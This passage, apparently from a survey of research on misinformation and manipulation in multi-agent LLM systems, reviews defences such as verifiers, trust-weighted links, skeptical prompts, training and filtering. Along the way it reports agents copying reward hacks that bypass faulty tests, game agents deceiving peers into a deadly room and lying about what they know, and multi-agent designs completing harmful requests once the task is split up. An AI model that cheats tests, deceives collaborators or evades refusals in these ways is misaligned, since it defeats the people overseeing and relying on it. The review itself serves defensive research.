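| Everyone hears everyone | 1.13 | 0.81 | 12.6% | 7.3% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Scale-free | 1.21 | 0.92 | 13.9% | 8.6% | 79.5% | 84.1% |

Switching from a fully connected network to a ring, with no other defense, reduced R₀ from 1.13 to 0.86. This was most of the reduction that the full defense achieved in the fully connected group.

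The exact values of R₀ deserve some caution. Jamshidi calculated them with a formula instead of counting how many agents each convinced agent went on to convince. The formula estimates how likely one agent is to adopt another's claim, based on the source's confidence, how much the two agents disagree and where they sit in the network. With the defense, false claims were still 8% more common in the last round than in the first, although an R₀ of 0.81 should mean that they become rarer from round to round. Some of the tables also disagree, with one giving an R₀ of 0.34 for runs without an attack and another giving 0.04. The drop in false claims is therefore better evidence for the defense than the reported fall of R₀ below the threshold.

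Jamshidi also tested each measure alone. The verifier cut false claims the most, to 8.9%, followed by trust weights (9.7%) and disabling agents (10.4%). The defense depends on the verifier's accuracy, and randomly altering 30% of the verifier's decisions raised R₀ back above one.

Disabling agents more readily lowered both false claims and accuracy. Reducing the limit from 20% to 10% raised the average number of disabled agents from 1.2 to 1.9 out of six. False claims fell further, from 7.2% to 6.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 84.1%. An agent that makes some false claims may still have information that the group needs.

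Without the defense, the share of false claims in this study rose from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve, whereas Abedini and colleagues found that larger groups were safer. The results probably differ because the false claims come from different sources. Abedini and colleagues kept a single attacker and added honest agents. In Jamshidi's system, any agent can produce a false claim of its own, so each new agent may introduce false claims as well as receive them.

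### Choosing whom to hear

A fixed ring blocks useful corrections along with errors. Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, choose new links in every round instead. In their system, DySCo, each of six agents hears only from the two peers with the highest scores:

score = 0.3 × trust + 0.2 × confidence + 0.25 × disagreement + 0.15 × relevance − 0.1 × length

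Trust in a peer depends on a verifier's grades and on how often the peer agrees with the majority. Disagreement is 1 if the two agents gave different answers to a multiple-choice question and 0 if they gave the same one. Disagreement affects which peer an agent hears from almost as much as going from the lowest trust to the highest, so the agent will usually hear from a peer who disagrees with it.

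Gou and Liu compared this with other ways of linking six agents, using 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. None of the agents was malicious.

| Links | School math | Logic | Commonsense | Tokens per math question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | 82.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% | 14,800 |
| Fixed ring | 80.1% | 74.3% | 82.0% | 4,200 |
| Two random peers | 80.5% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 4,200 |
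| Two most trusted peers | 81.8% | 75.6% | 83.1% | 4,200 |
| Two peers with the highest scores | 84.3% | 78.5% | 85.4% | 4,500 |

The ring, which had raised accuracy in Jamshidi's attacked groups, lowered it here. That fits R₀, since cutting links stops true claims as well as false ones, and an honest group has more true claims to lose. Choosing peers by trust alone saved tokens but did not beat full debate, while choosing them by the full score did. Without the score's disagreement term, math accuracy dropped from 84.3% to 82.1%, since trusted peers that already agree with an agent have little to correct.

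DySCo's lead over full debate grew with the size of the group. With twelve agents, it scored 86.8% on math, compared with 81.8% for full debate. But all the agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and fairly weak model. DySCo also weights the final vote by trust and confidence, so the choice of links may not explain the whole gain.

Pruning by trust could also create the star network that proved most dangerous in Abedini and colleagues' tests. If all five other agents choose the same trusted peer, that peer becomes a hub. Gou and Liu warn that an agent with a few lucky early answers could become the center of the discussion, and that a sparse network can split into clusters that never agree. They suggest adding occasional random links to guard against both problems.

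### When nobody means to mislead

Most false claims in a working system probably come from honest agents that read something false. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle et al., 2026) studied this case in three-agent debates on commonsense, factual and moral questions, using Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers gave a short false passage to one, two or all three agents. All the agents followed the same rules, and none was told to deceive.

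With one misinformed agent, the debates looked robust. To find out why, Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a majority vote among three copies of the same model that answered separately, with the same number of copies having read the false passage. Debate was never significantly better than this vote, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. *Dilution* had protected the group, since the two agents that never saw the passage could outvote the one that did, whereas discussion gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade them.

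When two or three agents were misinformed, debate beat the separate vote by up to 24 points, although Llama did not benefit on every task. But when all three agents had read the passage, debate still scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single agent that hadn't read it.

The study also counted how often agents switched to the misinformed agent's answer. Depending on the model and task, its two peers together made 0.17 to 0.53 such switches per debate, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 switches to the answer of an agent that hadn't read the passage. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a reproduction number directly, and the value is below one. The misinformed agent drew more switches because it disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last, not because it was more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed. Peers adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last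 and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

True information had an advantage over false information on the commonsense questions. When only one of the three agents had read a passage, the group got 48% to 81% of the full benefit of a helpful true passage, but only 25% to 28% of the full damage of a false one. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and one model showed no difference on them.

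Becker and colleagues then warned every agent in its instructions that "any extra information provided to participants may be unreliable or incorrect" and told it to check such information against its own knowledge and the task before relying on it. When all three agents had read the false passage and the group voted, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and the gain was significant in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. When the last speaker's answer decided the result, the gain reached 28 points. With only one misinformed agent, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points in some combinations and made little difference in the rest.

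When the passage was true or there was no passage, accuracy changed by −6 to +3 points, and no change was statistically significant. Each test used about 100 to 150 questions, so a small loss is still possible. The note seems to have done more than make the agents generally cautious, because they resisted false passages without rejecting true ones to the same extent. It probably works best when agents know enough to do the check. It clearly helped fully misinformed groups in every combination except Llama on the factual questions, where an agent is less likely to know the answer already.

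Adding a verifier at the end of the debate never improved accuracy. The verifier read the whole discussion and listed the claims that the task didn't support, and the agents saw this list before they gave their final answers and voted. The list changed 2% to 25% of the groups' answers, and on moral questions it lowered the accuracy of two models by 7 to 8 points. Becker and colleagues blame the timing, since the agents had already settled on their solutions. The verifier's instructions not to solve the task or name an answer may also have limited it. The researchers tested it only in groups with one misinformed agent, where the skeptical note had also done little.

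### Claims that outlast their source

After an agent leaves a debate, what it wrote may remain in other agents' memories or in shared documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, using a simulated network whose agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a small artificial web. A few of the agents promoted one of 540 invented claims and published articles supporting it. When an honest agent accepted the claim, it also published a supporting article, which others could then find and treat as evidence.

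Up to 96% of the honest agents accepted the claims, depending on the model and the setting. The shape of the network affected how fast a claim spread. Acceptance barely declined after the agents that had started the claim stopped communicating. In terms of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the stored articles had replaced the agent whose opinion never changes.

Yu and colleagues compared general precautions taken from the start with corrections made after a false claim had spread. Specific refutations and corrections by the platform worked better than the precautions. In the best case, acceptance fell from 84.4% to 27.8%, but no measure removed the false beliefs entirely. A developer who discovers a false claim should therefore correct the stored copies as well as the agent that wrote them.

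Memory can also be used as a defense. Peigné and colleagues (2025), cited in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025), studied malicious instructions that pass from agent to agent. They tested "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled such an instruction safely. The vaccines reduced the spread of the instructions but tended to make the agents collaborate less well. The vaccines target instructions, so their effect on false factual claims could be different.

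### When agents copy what a peer does

Agents can pick up a peer's behavior without anyone making a claim. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The rules told agents to report such a test and forbade them to write code just to get past it. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

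Rejecting a cheat reduced copying, but many agents still copied it. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The rejected code still showed a working way past the test, which agents could not pass honestly.

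A similar problem could arise if an evidence gate rejects a false claim but leaves it where other agents can read it. Vaid has not tested whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying.

To study spread on a larger scale, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

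The planted cheater did not cause all of this. It had only six neighbors, about 3% of the remaining agents, so most of the first 11% must have cheated for other reasons. Some probably cheated because they saw honest code fail, which raised cheating in a separate experiment even when no cheat was visible. The spread also depended on the task, since none of the agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

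Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the planted honest agents warned their neighbors about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

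The choice of model mattered too. Agents on Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, while most agents on the OpenAI models copied the cheat. Agents that don't copy a cheat also don't pass it on, so mixing them in might slow its spread, but Vaid ran each large network on a single model.

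## What skepticism costs in collaboration

An agent that won't copy a cheat helps stop it from spreading, but so does an agent that copies nothing from anyone. The same doubt applies to most of the methods so far. Harmful revisions can drop because an agent has become better at telling good advice from bad, or just because it accepts less advice overall, in which case it also misses useful corrections.

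### Six mitigations, scored on both axes

Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open-weight models, released between 2023 and 2026 and with 14 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions with no answer options). Each model first answered every question alone. They then asked it again in a fresh prompt, telling it that four other AI assistants had all agreed on an answer. That answer was wrong if the model had been right, to test its resistance, and right if the model had been wrong, to test its receptivity.

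With no mitigation, average resistance was 74.9% on MMLU, 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA. Receptivity on the same benchmarks was 59.6%, 70.0% and 94.3%. The models relied most on their peers where they were least able to check an answer, which is sensible. Larger models were no harder to mislead than smaller ones, but models were much harder to mislead on subjects they knew well. Across MMLU's 57 subjects, the correlation between accuracy and how often models gave in to a wrong group was −0.92.

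The table shows how six mitigations changed these averages. Each cell gives the change in resistance, then the change in receptivity, in percentage points. The first four come from earlier research, and Hussain and Nielbo designed the other two.

| Method | What it adds | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | One of the four peers gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
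| Question Distillation | "Focus only on the question", ignoring how peers framed their answers | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | The model is a confident, independent expert | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Change the answer only for a specific reason | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
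| Reasoning-first | Work through the question step by step, then answer | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

### The frontier

The first five methods require an immediate answer. When resistance is plotted against receptivity, these methods and the untreated models fall close to a single downward-sloping line, which Hussain and Nielbo call the *resistance–receptivity frontier*. The line explains 88% of the variation in average resistance on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA. On MMLU, each additional point of resistance comes with a loss of about two points of receptivity. When fitted to one model at a time, the line still slopes downward for 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and for all of them on the other two datasets, so the tradeoff is not a result of averaging over very different models.

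The signal-detection formulas lead to much the same conclusion. The MMLU averages imply a d′ of 0.91 with no mitigation and between 0.80 and 0.94 with the five methods, so none of the methods clearly made the models better at telling right peers from wrong ones.

Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration to avoid a general lean toward the model's own answer, but it still landed on the line. Their explanation is that a confident wrong peer and a confident right one look identical in the prompt, so any instruction to favor one answer applies to both. They argue that rising above the line requires information from outside the exchange.

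That argument is strongest for the messages Hussain and Nielbo used. The peers in these tests only asserted an answer, so their messages gave a careful reader nothing to judge. When peers comment on each other's reasoning, as in Bao and colleagues' TrueMAD, agents can correct more mistakes without giving up many right answers. Hussain and Nielbo also tried only one wording of each method, so a better prompt may exist.

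Moving along the line can still improve accuracy. Suppose the peers always disagree with the agent and are right whenever it is wrong. With the MMLU figures, Reflection then raises accuracy for an agent that alone is right more than about 66% of the time and lowers it for a less accurate one.

### When reasoning improved both

Reasoning-first was the exception, though only on some questions. Its two gains on MMLU as a whole were too small to distinguish from zero. Hussain and Nielbo then separated subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics, physics and accounting, from those that mostly require recall, such as history, law and medicine.

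| MMLU subjects | Resistance, no mitigation | Resistance, reasoning | Receptivity, no mitigation | Receptivity, reasoning | d′, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 derivable | 70.7% | 77.9% | 62.9% | 72.5% | 0.9, 1.4 |
| 37 recall | 76.3% | 77.1% | 57.9% | 56.7% | 0.9, 0.9 |

On the derivable subjects, a model that works out the answer has evidence independent of its peers. Easier questions can't explain the result, because the models were less accurate on the derivable subjects (66.0%) than on the recall subjects (79.2%). But the model has to be able to finish the derivation. Many GPQA answers can also be worked out, but these models averaged only 36.9% on GPQA, and reasoning left them on the frontier.

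The researchers chose this split after they had seen the pattern across datasets, which is usually a reason for suspicion. A rater who knew nothing about the study used their written criterion and sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The difference also appeared in each half of the subject list. Both checks reuse the same models and questions, and the gain in receptivity is barely distinguishable from zero, so the finding needs a test on new data.

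Hussain and Nielbo's result also seems to conflict with that of Qu and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning reduced both harmful and beneficial revisions. The order of events may explain the difference. Qu and colleagues' models could rely on an argument they had already made, while Hussain and Nielbo's models saw their peers' answers first and then reasoned once, with no earlier answer in view. Hussain and Nielbo advise developers to have an agent derive its answer before it sees its peers' answers, but they did not test that order. A developer who follows their advice should measure receptivity, since the agent may defend its own derivation.

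They also predict that a search or a tool call would help a model reject more wrong answers without rejecting more corrections, on questions where reasoning can't. Liu's trials support the first part, since giving Claude Opus 5 full tools made it far less likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer, but Liu did not test how readily the model accepts corrections when it has those tools.

### Testing balanced training against the frontier

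A method beats the frontier if it keeps more right answers than the frontier line predicts at the same receptivity. Improving both receptivity and the share of right answers kept is sufficient but not necessary. The line must also come from the same models, questions and peers, because a line measured on MMLU can't be used to judge a method tested on trivia.

Results from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. Resist-only training made their two smaller models more resistant but less receptive, so a line from each untrained model to its resist-only version shows how much receptivity was lost per unit of resistance gained. The balanced models can then be compared with that line.

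| Model | Right answers kept, untrained | Right answers kept, balanced | Wrong answers corrected, untrained | Wrong answers corrected, balanced | Right answers kept, predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.3% | 53.0% | 65.6% | 59.2% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 61.7% | 59.2% | 60.2% | 26% |

Both models finish above the line, by about 22 and 35 points. Mistral-7B does so even though it accepts fewer corrections than before, but that drop is about as large as the variation between training runs. The 70B model improved on both axes, so the line isn't needed to judge it.

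A frontier drawn from two points is crude, but the margins are large enough that a curve with constant d′ gives almost the same predictions. It is harder to explain how training achieved this without new information at test time. The trained Llama model adopts whichever answer it assigns the higher probability, so training may have taught it to use knowledge it already had. Nobody has yet run a balanced model on Hussain and Nielbo's test, in which peers only assert an answer.

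A peer's track record is information from outside the exchange, so it should also help an agent resist wrong answers without becoming less receptive to correct ones. Zhou and colleagues report large gains in accuracy from peer profiles, but they don't separate the effect on resistance from the effect on receptivity.

### Doubting a true warning

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation in which agents can't check a warning and lose points if they wrongly ignore it. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one that is deadly. An agent scores 2 points if it is alone in a food room, 1 if it shares the room with one other agent, 0 if it shares with two or more, and −1 if it enters the deadly room. The agents have 35 seconds to talk and another 35 to cast votes they can't change. One agent learns from the game which room is deadly, and the others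 don't know that anyone has this information.

Eight recent models took turns in the informed role over 392 games. The informed agent acted deceptively in 73% of them, often by steering another agent into the death room. But in 79 games it was honest, and it warned a total of 237 other agents. About half of those agents doubted the warning aloud, by rejecting it, asking for a justification or questioning the motive behind it. Of those that voiced doubt, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest.

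Skepticism may not have caused the doubled losses. Casey and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, that agents objected because the group's plan had already sent them to the deadly room. Only 15 of the 237 were in that position when the first warning arrived, and they voiced doubt less often than the others (20% versus 54%).

Other explanations are possible because doubt was not assigned at random. An agent that disbelieves a warning is likely both to say so and to act on that disbelief. In that case the disbelief caused the harm, and instructing agents to stop arguing would not save anyone. The warnings also varied in clarity. Some honest agents named the death room, while others only called it risky or steered people elsewhere without giving a reason. Vagueness could make a warning both provoke doubt and fail to persuade.

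An experiment with two honest versions of Qwen3.6-27B suggests that the warning does matter. One version gave longer warnings. Only 4% of the agents it warned voiced doubt, and nobody entered the death room in any of its 49 games. The other version, made honest by a different method, sent one-line warnings. Of the agents it warned, 37% voiced doubt, and somebody entered the death room in 22% of its games. This version was also slower to respond, so some of its warnings may have come too late.

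The link between doubt and loss also differs by model. Among all agents that received a warning from anyone, Grok 4.6 agents entered the room they were warned about in 11 of 12 cases when they had voiced doubt and in 11 of 35 when they hadn't. GPT-5.6 Sol agents entered at the same rate whether they had voiced doubt (6 of 27) or not (4 of 18). Some models can evidently question a warning and still heed it. Skepticism probably contributed to the losses, but these results can't show how much.

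There was reason to doubt the warning. Under the rules, nobody could identify the death room by looking, and an agent might invent a warning to keep a room for itself. The payoffs also favored disbelief, since an agent choosing between having the room named in the warning to itself and sharing another one does better in the named room unless it thinks the warning has at least a 45% chance of being true.

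Casey and colleagues then reran the games and told the uninformed agents that one of the agents knew which room was deadly, without saying which. They told the informed agent that the others knew this. When the informed agent was honest, somebody entered the death room in 88% of the original games but in only 0.4% of the new ones, or 1 game in 229. Clearer warnings explain little of this drop, because somebody entered the death room in 81% of the original games in which the informed agent had named it.

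The added sentence gave agents a reason to think a warning could be based on knowledge. Deception also fell sharply in six of the eight models. But informed agents still falsely denied having the information in 39 games. In another game, Claude Fable 5 admitted to being the informed agent and then named a safe room as the deadly one. Agents that expect someone to know the answer are more prepared to believe a true warning, but also a false one like this.

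### What safeguards cost on harmless tasks

Some costs of skepticism appear even when no agent says anything false. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measured how security designs for groups of agents affect harmless work. These designs target attacks, but they intervene at the same points as an evidence gate or a verifier.

In a *dual-LLM* design, one model reads the output of tools and passes a summary to the main model, which never sees the original. With GPT-5.4, completion of harmless browser tasks fell from 90.5% to 80.8%. These figures come from only 42 and 52 tasks, so the drop could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for coding, where the share of issues resolved fell by 9.2 points in a comparison on the same 50 tasks. The summaries leave out details that the main model needs, even when there is no threat to guard against.

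A monitor that reviewed each action wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of the harmless coding tasks, but the agents usually found another way to proceed, and the share of issues resolved did not detectably change. A more lenient setting reduced wrongful blocks from 27 to 3. The retries still use time and tokens, which a completion rate does not measure.

### The costs side by side

The table lists the reported downsides of each method. A dash means there is no figure to give, not that the method has no downside. The tests differ too much for the table to rank the methods.

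| Method | Study | Lost corrections or true claims | Lost accuracy or task completion | Extra computation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection prompt | Hussain and Nielbo | 15.3 points, MMLU | – | – | – |
| One-sentence warning about unreliable information | Becker and colleagues | – | No significant change | One sentence per prompt | – |
| Resist-only training | Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | 47.8 points, Llama-3.1-70B | 29.2 points on trivia before any challenge | – | – |
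| Balanced training | Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | 6.4 points for Mistral-7B, none for Llama | – | – | – |
| Reputation weights | Zhang and colleagues | – | 1.7 points on programming with honest agents | – | – |
| Peer profiles | Zhou and colleagues | – | 7.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA with honest peers | – | – |
| Confidence threshold and pooling | Elahi and colleagues | – | About 1 point on MMLU against ordinary debate | – | – |
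| Second judgment at an evidence gate | *PRIME* | – | 2.4 points on the score for useful results | 1.2 more calls per task | – |
| Written feedback between peers | Bao and colleagues | – | None on average | 68 calls per question instead of 20 | – |
| Fixed rules and a second model | Eminovic and colleagues | – | None detected | Up to two revisions per blocked entry | – |
| Checking every remembered fact | Wang and colleagues | – | 24.5 points on AppWorld | – | – |
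| Optional tests of a partner | Chu and Huang | – | – | Unneeded tests in 29 of 32 cases, Claude Sonnet 5 | – |
| Checks under a deadline | Chen | – | – | 5.6 checks per game, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rounds without a volunteer caused 99% of its deaths |
| Proof attached to messages | Ghosh | 14 of 83 honest messages not accepted | – | No tokens, but messages 7 to 13 times larger | About a second |
| Signed requirements with a program's check | Chen and colleagues | – | 33.3 points for gpt-oss-20b | – | Microseconds per check |
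| Fixed ring of agents | Gou and Liu | – | 1.9 points on school math | 72% fewer tokens | – |
| Summarized tool output | Hagag and colleagues | – | 9.2 points on coding | – | – |
| Monitor on each action | Hagag and colleagues | – | None detected | Retries after false blocks in 28% of tasks | – |

The table's column for lost corrections is nearly empty, although that column would show whether a method has only made agents stubborn. Most researchers report final accuracy, which can hide lost corrections if the agents were usually right to begin with. The table omits Peigné and colleagues' vaccine memories because the only drawback reported for them is that agents tended to collaborate less well in general.

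Dividing extra computation by the number of errors it prevents makes methods easier to compare. Bao and colleagues' feedback adds 48 calls per question and raises the accuracy of the group's vote by 3.5 percentage points, or about 1,400 calls for each additional right answer. The second judgment in *PRIME* prevents one wrongly approved conclusion for roughly every 30 extra calls, though it also lowers the score for useful results. The calls differ in length and the tasks in difficulty, but a gap this large suggests that a developer should try a narrow check at the approval step before adding a full round of feedback.

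## Building skepticism into the model or into the system

Balanced training changes how the model responds to another agent, while a check at the approval step leaves the model unchanged. A developer who has the resources for only one could reasonably choose either.

The case for training skepticism into the model is that designers can't list every kind of peer an agent will meet. Suppose the teammate in the bug example reports something nobody planned for, such as a server clock that jumps backward after each restart. A vote count or a valid signature doesn't help judge whether the report is plausible, but a model can at least weigh it against what it knows about clocks and servers. The model also brings its trained skepticism to every system that uses it, including those whose developers never thought about false claims.

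An advantage of building skepticism into the system is that a developer can read a rule, test it and change it the same day. Rules also work with a rented model whose weights the developer can't change. Persuasive wording doesn't alter a rule written in ordinary code, but it may sway a model, which has to read the message to judge it. Training gives less assurance because a developer can only estimate a disposition by testing it, and later training may erase it, as happened with the Qwen3-8B negotiator that learned to give its money away.

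### Controlling who reads whom

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, left the debating models untouched and trained two small networks outside them. In their system, DEAR, a program compares every pair of agents after each round. It averages the similarity of their conclusions and the similarity of their reasoning into one score from 0 to 1, then converts the scores into each agent's leaning toward each peer and its overall uncertainty:

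leaning toward a peer = similarity to that peer / (sum of similarities + number of agents)

uncertainty = number of agents / (sum of similarities + number of agents)

In a group of three, an agent with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to its peers has leanings of 0.20 and 0.13 and an uncertainty of 0.67. The first network uses these numbers to choose which peers' answers each agent reads in the next round. The second sets how random each agent's output is. Both learn from whether the group's final answer is right.

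The table shows what three copies of Qwen3-8B did when one of them disagreed with the other two. A harmful switch is a change from a right answer to the majority's wrong one, and a beneficial switch is a change from a wrong answer to the majority's right one. The networks had trained on different questions from GSM8K (school math) and ARC-C (school science), but not on any from the other two benchmarks.

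| Benchmark | Harmful switches, ordinary debate | Harmful switches, DEAR | Beneficial switches, ordinary debate | Beneficial switches, DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500 | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| ARC-C | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

Both rates improved on every benchmark, so DEAR did more than make the agents cautious. On MATH-500, the figures imply that d′ rose from 0.6 to 1.8.

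It is unclear how this works, because the networks receive only the similarity scores and a tag for each agent, not the question or the answers. Each agent had its own persona, such as a fact checker or a careful reader, so the networks may have learned which persona to favor. They may also have learned that agreement is stronger evidence when agents reach it by different reasoning. Some switches may be unrelated to peers, since an agent can find its own mistake on a second try without reading any other agent.

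On one physics question, a single agent had the right answer and the other two shared a wrong one. DEAR kept the lone agent from reading the others for a round but let them continue reading it, and both eventually adopted its answer. If the lone agent had been wrong, the same isolation would have kept it from seeing a correction.

DEAR averaged 72.3% accuracy on four math benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate, and used a third as many tokens per question. A simple vote without debate scored 65.2% and used even fewer tokens than DEAR. DEAR also worked with models that its developers could access only through a paid service. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, average accuracy on three math tests rose from 49.3% to 62.6%, though each test had at most 100 questions.

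The networks lost part of their advantage on new kinds of questions. With GPT-4o-mini, networks trained on science questions kept 69% and 75% of their gain over ordinary debate on two math benchmarks. Networks trained on math kept 62.5% of their gain on GPQA and only 35% on TruthfulQA. A learned controller can therefore fail on unfamiliar material just as a trained model can, and it is no easier to interpret than any other neural network. Replacing it takes much less computation, however, since training took less than five hours on one graphics card.

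### Picking the answer closest to the rest

A fixed rule avoids that problem. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, give each subtask to a group of agents and keep the single answer that most resembles the others. Their rule, SecMAS, assumes that at most f of the m agents in the group are malicious. A program measures how similar each pair of answers is in meaning and scores them:

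score of an answer = sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 answers nearest to it

Suppose ten agents answer and f is 4, so each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the four nearest answers. Honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.5 to a false one. The liars all send the same text, so their answers have a similarity of 1 to one another. Each honest answer scores 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. With four liars, each false answer scores 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 and loses, but with five, each scores 4 × 1 = 4 and wins.

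The researchers tested the rule on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, with two malicious agents in a group of ten. When a manager agent summarized the ten answers instead, the strongest attack led to a wrong final answer on 61% of the news tasks. In that test, the attacker didn't know the honest answers, the manager's model or how the manager would combine the answers. With SecMAS, the same attack succeeded on at most 2% of tasks in any field, even when the attacker knew all three.

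The rule fails if f is too low. With f at 1 and two attackers, it became vulnerable again. When there was no attack, raising f hardly changed the quality of the results, so Wang and colleagues suggest setting it just below half the group. The larger drawback is having to run ten agents on every subtask.

Without an attack, SecMAS produced answers of about the same quality as five other methods of combining agents' answers. But these tasks barely tested the harm of discarding minority answers. The grading model found no wrong final answers when there was no attack, so the honest majority had little to learn from a dissenter. If nine agents blame the timeout and the tenth has found the faulty clock, SecMAS will drop the tenth agent's answer, however good its evidence.

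The rule also doesn't check whether the nine agents share a model or a source. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, that this can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. The mathematical guarantee for SecMAS depends on a related condition, that honest agents' answers cluster around the correct one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold when this condition isn't met.

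### Reading signals inside a model and acting outside it

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. A separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B reads each message before the receiver does, but isn't prompted to judge it. A program records the model's *attention weights*, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the text. The program then averages these weights into 32 numbers, one for each attention head.

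Six small statistical models then estimate from these numbers whether the message has a factual error, faulty logic, irrelevant content, bias, unclear wording or poor language. The researchers trained them on more than 20,000 examples, in which each bad message had exactly one of the six flaws. If any estimate passes its threshold, the program blocks the message.

Across four benchmarks and three network shapes, the filter caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages, while asking GPT-4o to rate the messages caught 50% to 68%. The filter used Llama's attention, so this comparison doesn't show that a model's attention can reveal malicious messages that the same model's ratings would miss. The filter took 0.41 seconds per message, compared with 11.7 for the ratings, and it worked about as well when the agents ran on GPT-4o. A developer can therefore use it with agents whose models' internal signals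 they can't access.

In a fully connected group of agents answering physics questions, planted misinformation raised the error rate from 39.6% to 63.9%, and the filter lowered it to 46.8%. Without an attack, the filter raised error rates by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, although He and colleagues reported a loss below 2%.

Factual errors were the hardest flaw to detect from attention alone. At a threshold that caught 91% of them, the program also flagged 33% of messages with no factual error. He et al. therefore send uncertain cases to a second model that can search the web. Dividing the work this way is sensible because a model's attention can't reveal a fact the model never learned.

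The system also removes an agent if the filter flagged more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. This rule removed every attacker and no honest agent, but an agent that lies once in 20 queries would never reach the limit. He and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the filter. They argue that an attacker would need access to the filter's scores to do this, and the scores stay inside the system. However, Llama's weights are public and they share their training examples, so an attacker could build a close copy of the filter and practice on it.

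### When the design matters less

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of model and design. It studies harmful requests from users and compares a single agent with 12 multi-agent designs on the same tasks. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o. In the chain, each agent passes its output to the next, and in the mesh, agents message each other without a leader.

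| Design | Harmful browser tasks completed | Ordinary browser tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed | Ordinary coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Lead agent and four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% |

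With a lead agent and two specialists, GPT-4o completed 38% of the harmful browser tasks, 3.8 times as many as it did alone. Hagag and colleagues think splitting up a task hides its purpose. A specialist told only to click a button can't tell that the click is part of a fraud, while agents in the mesh see the whole request and can refuse it. In the coding chain, a harmful request reached the later agents looking like an ordinary specification. No design was safest in every case, so a developer has to test each one on the work it will do.

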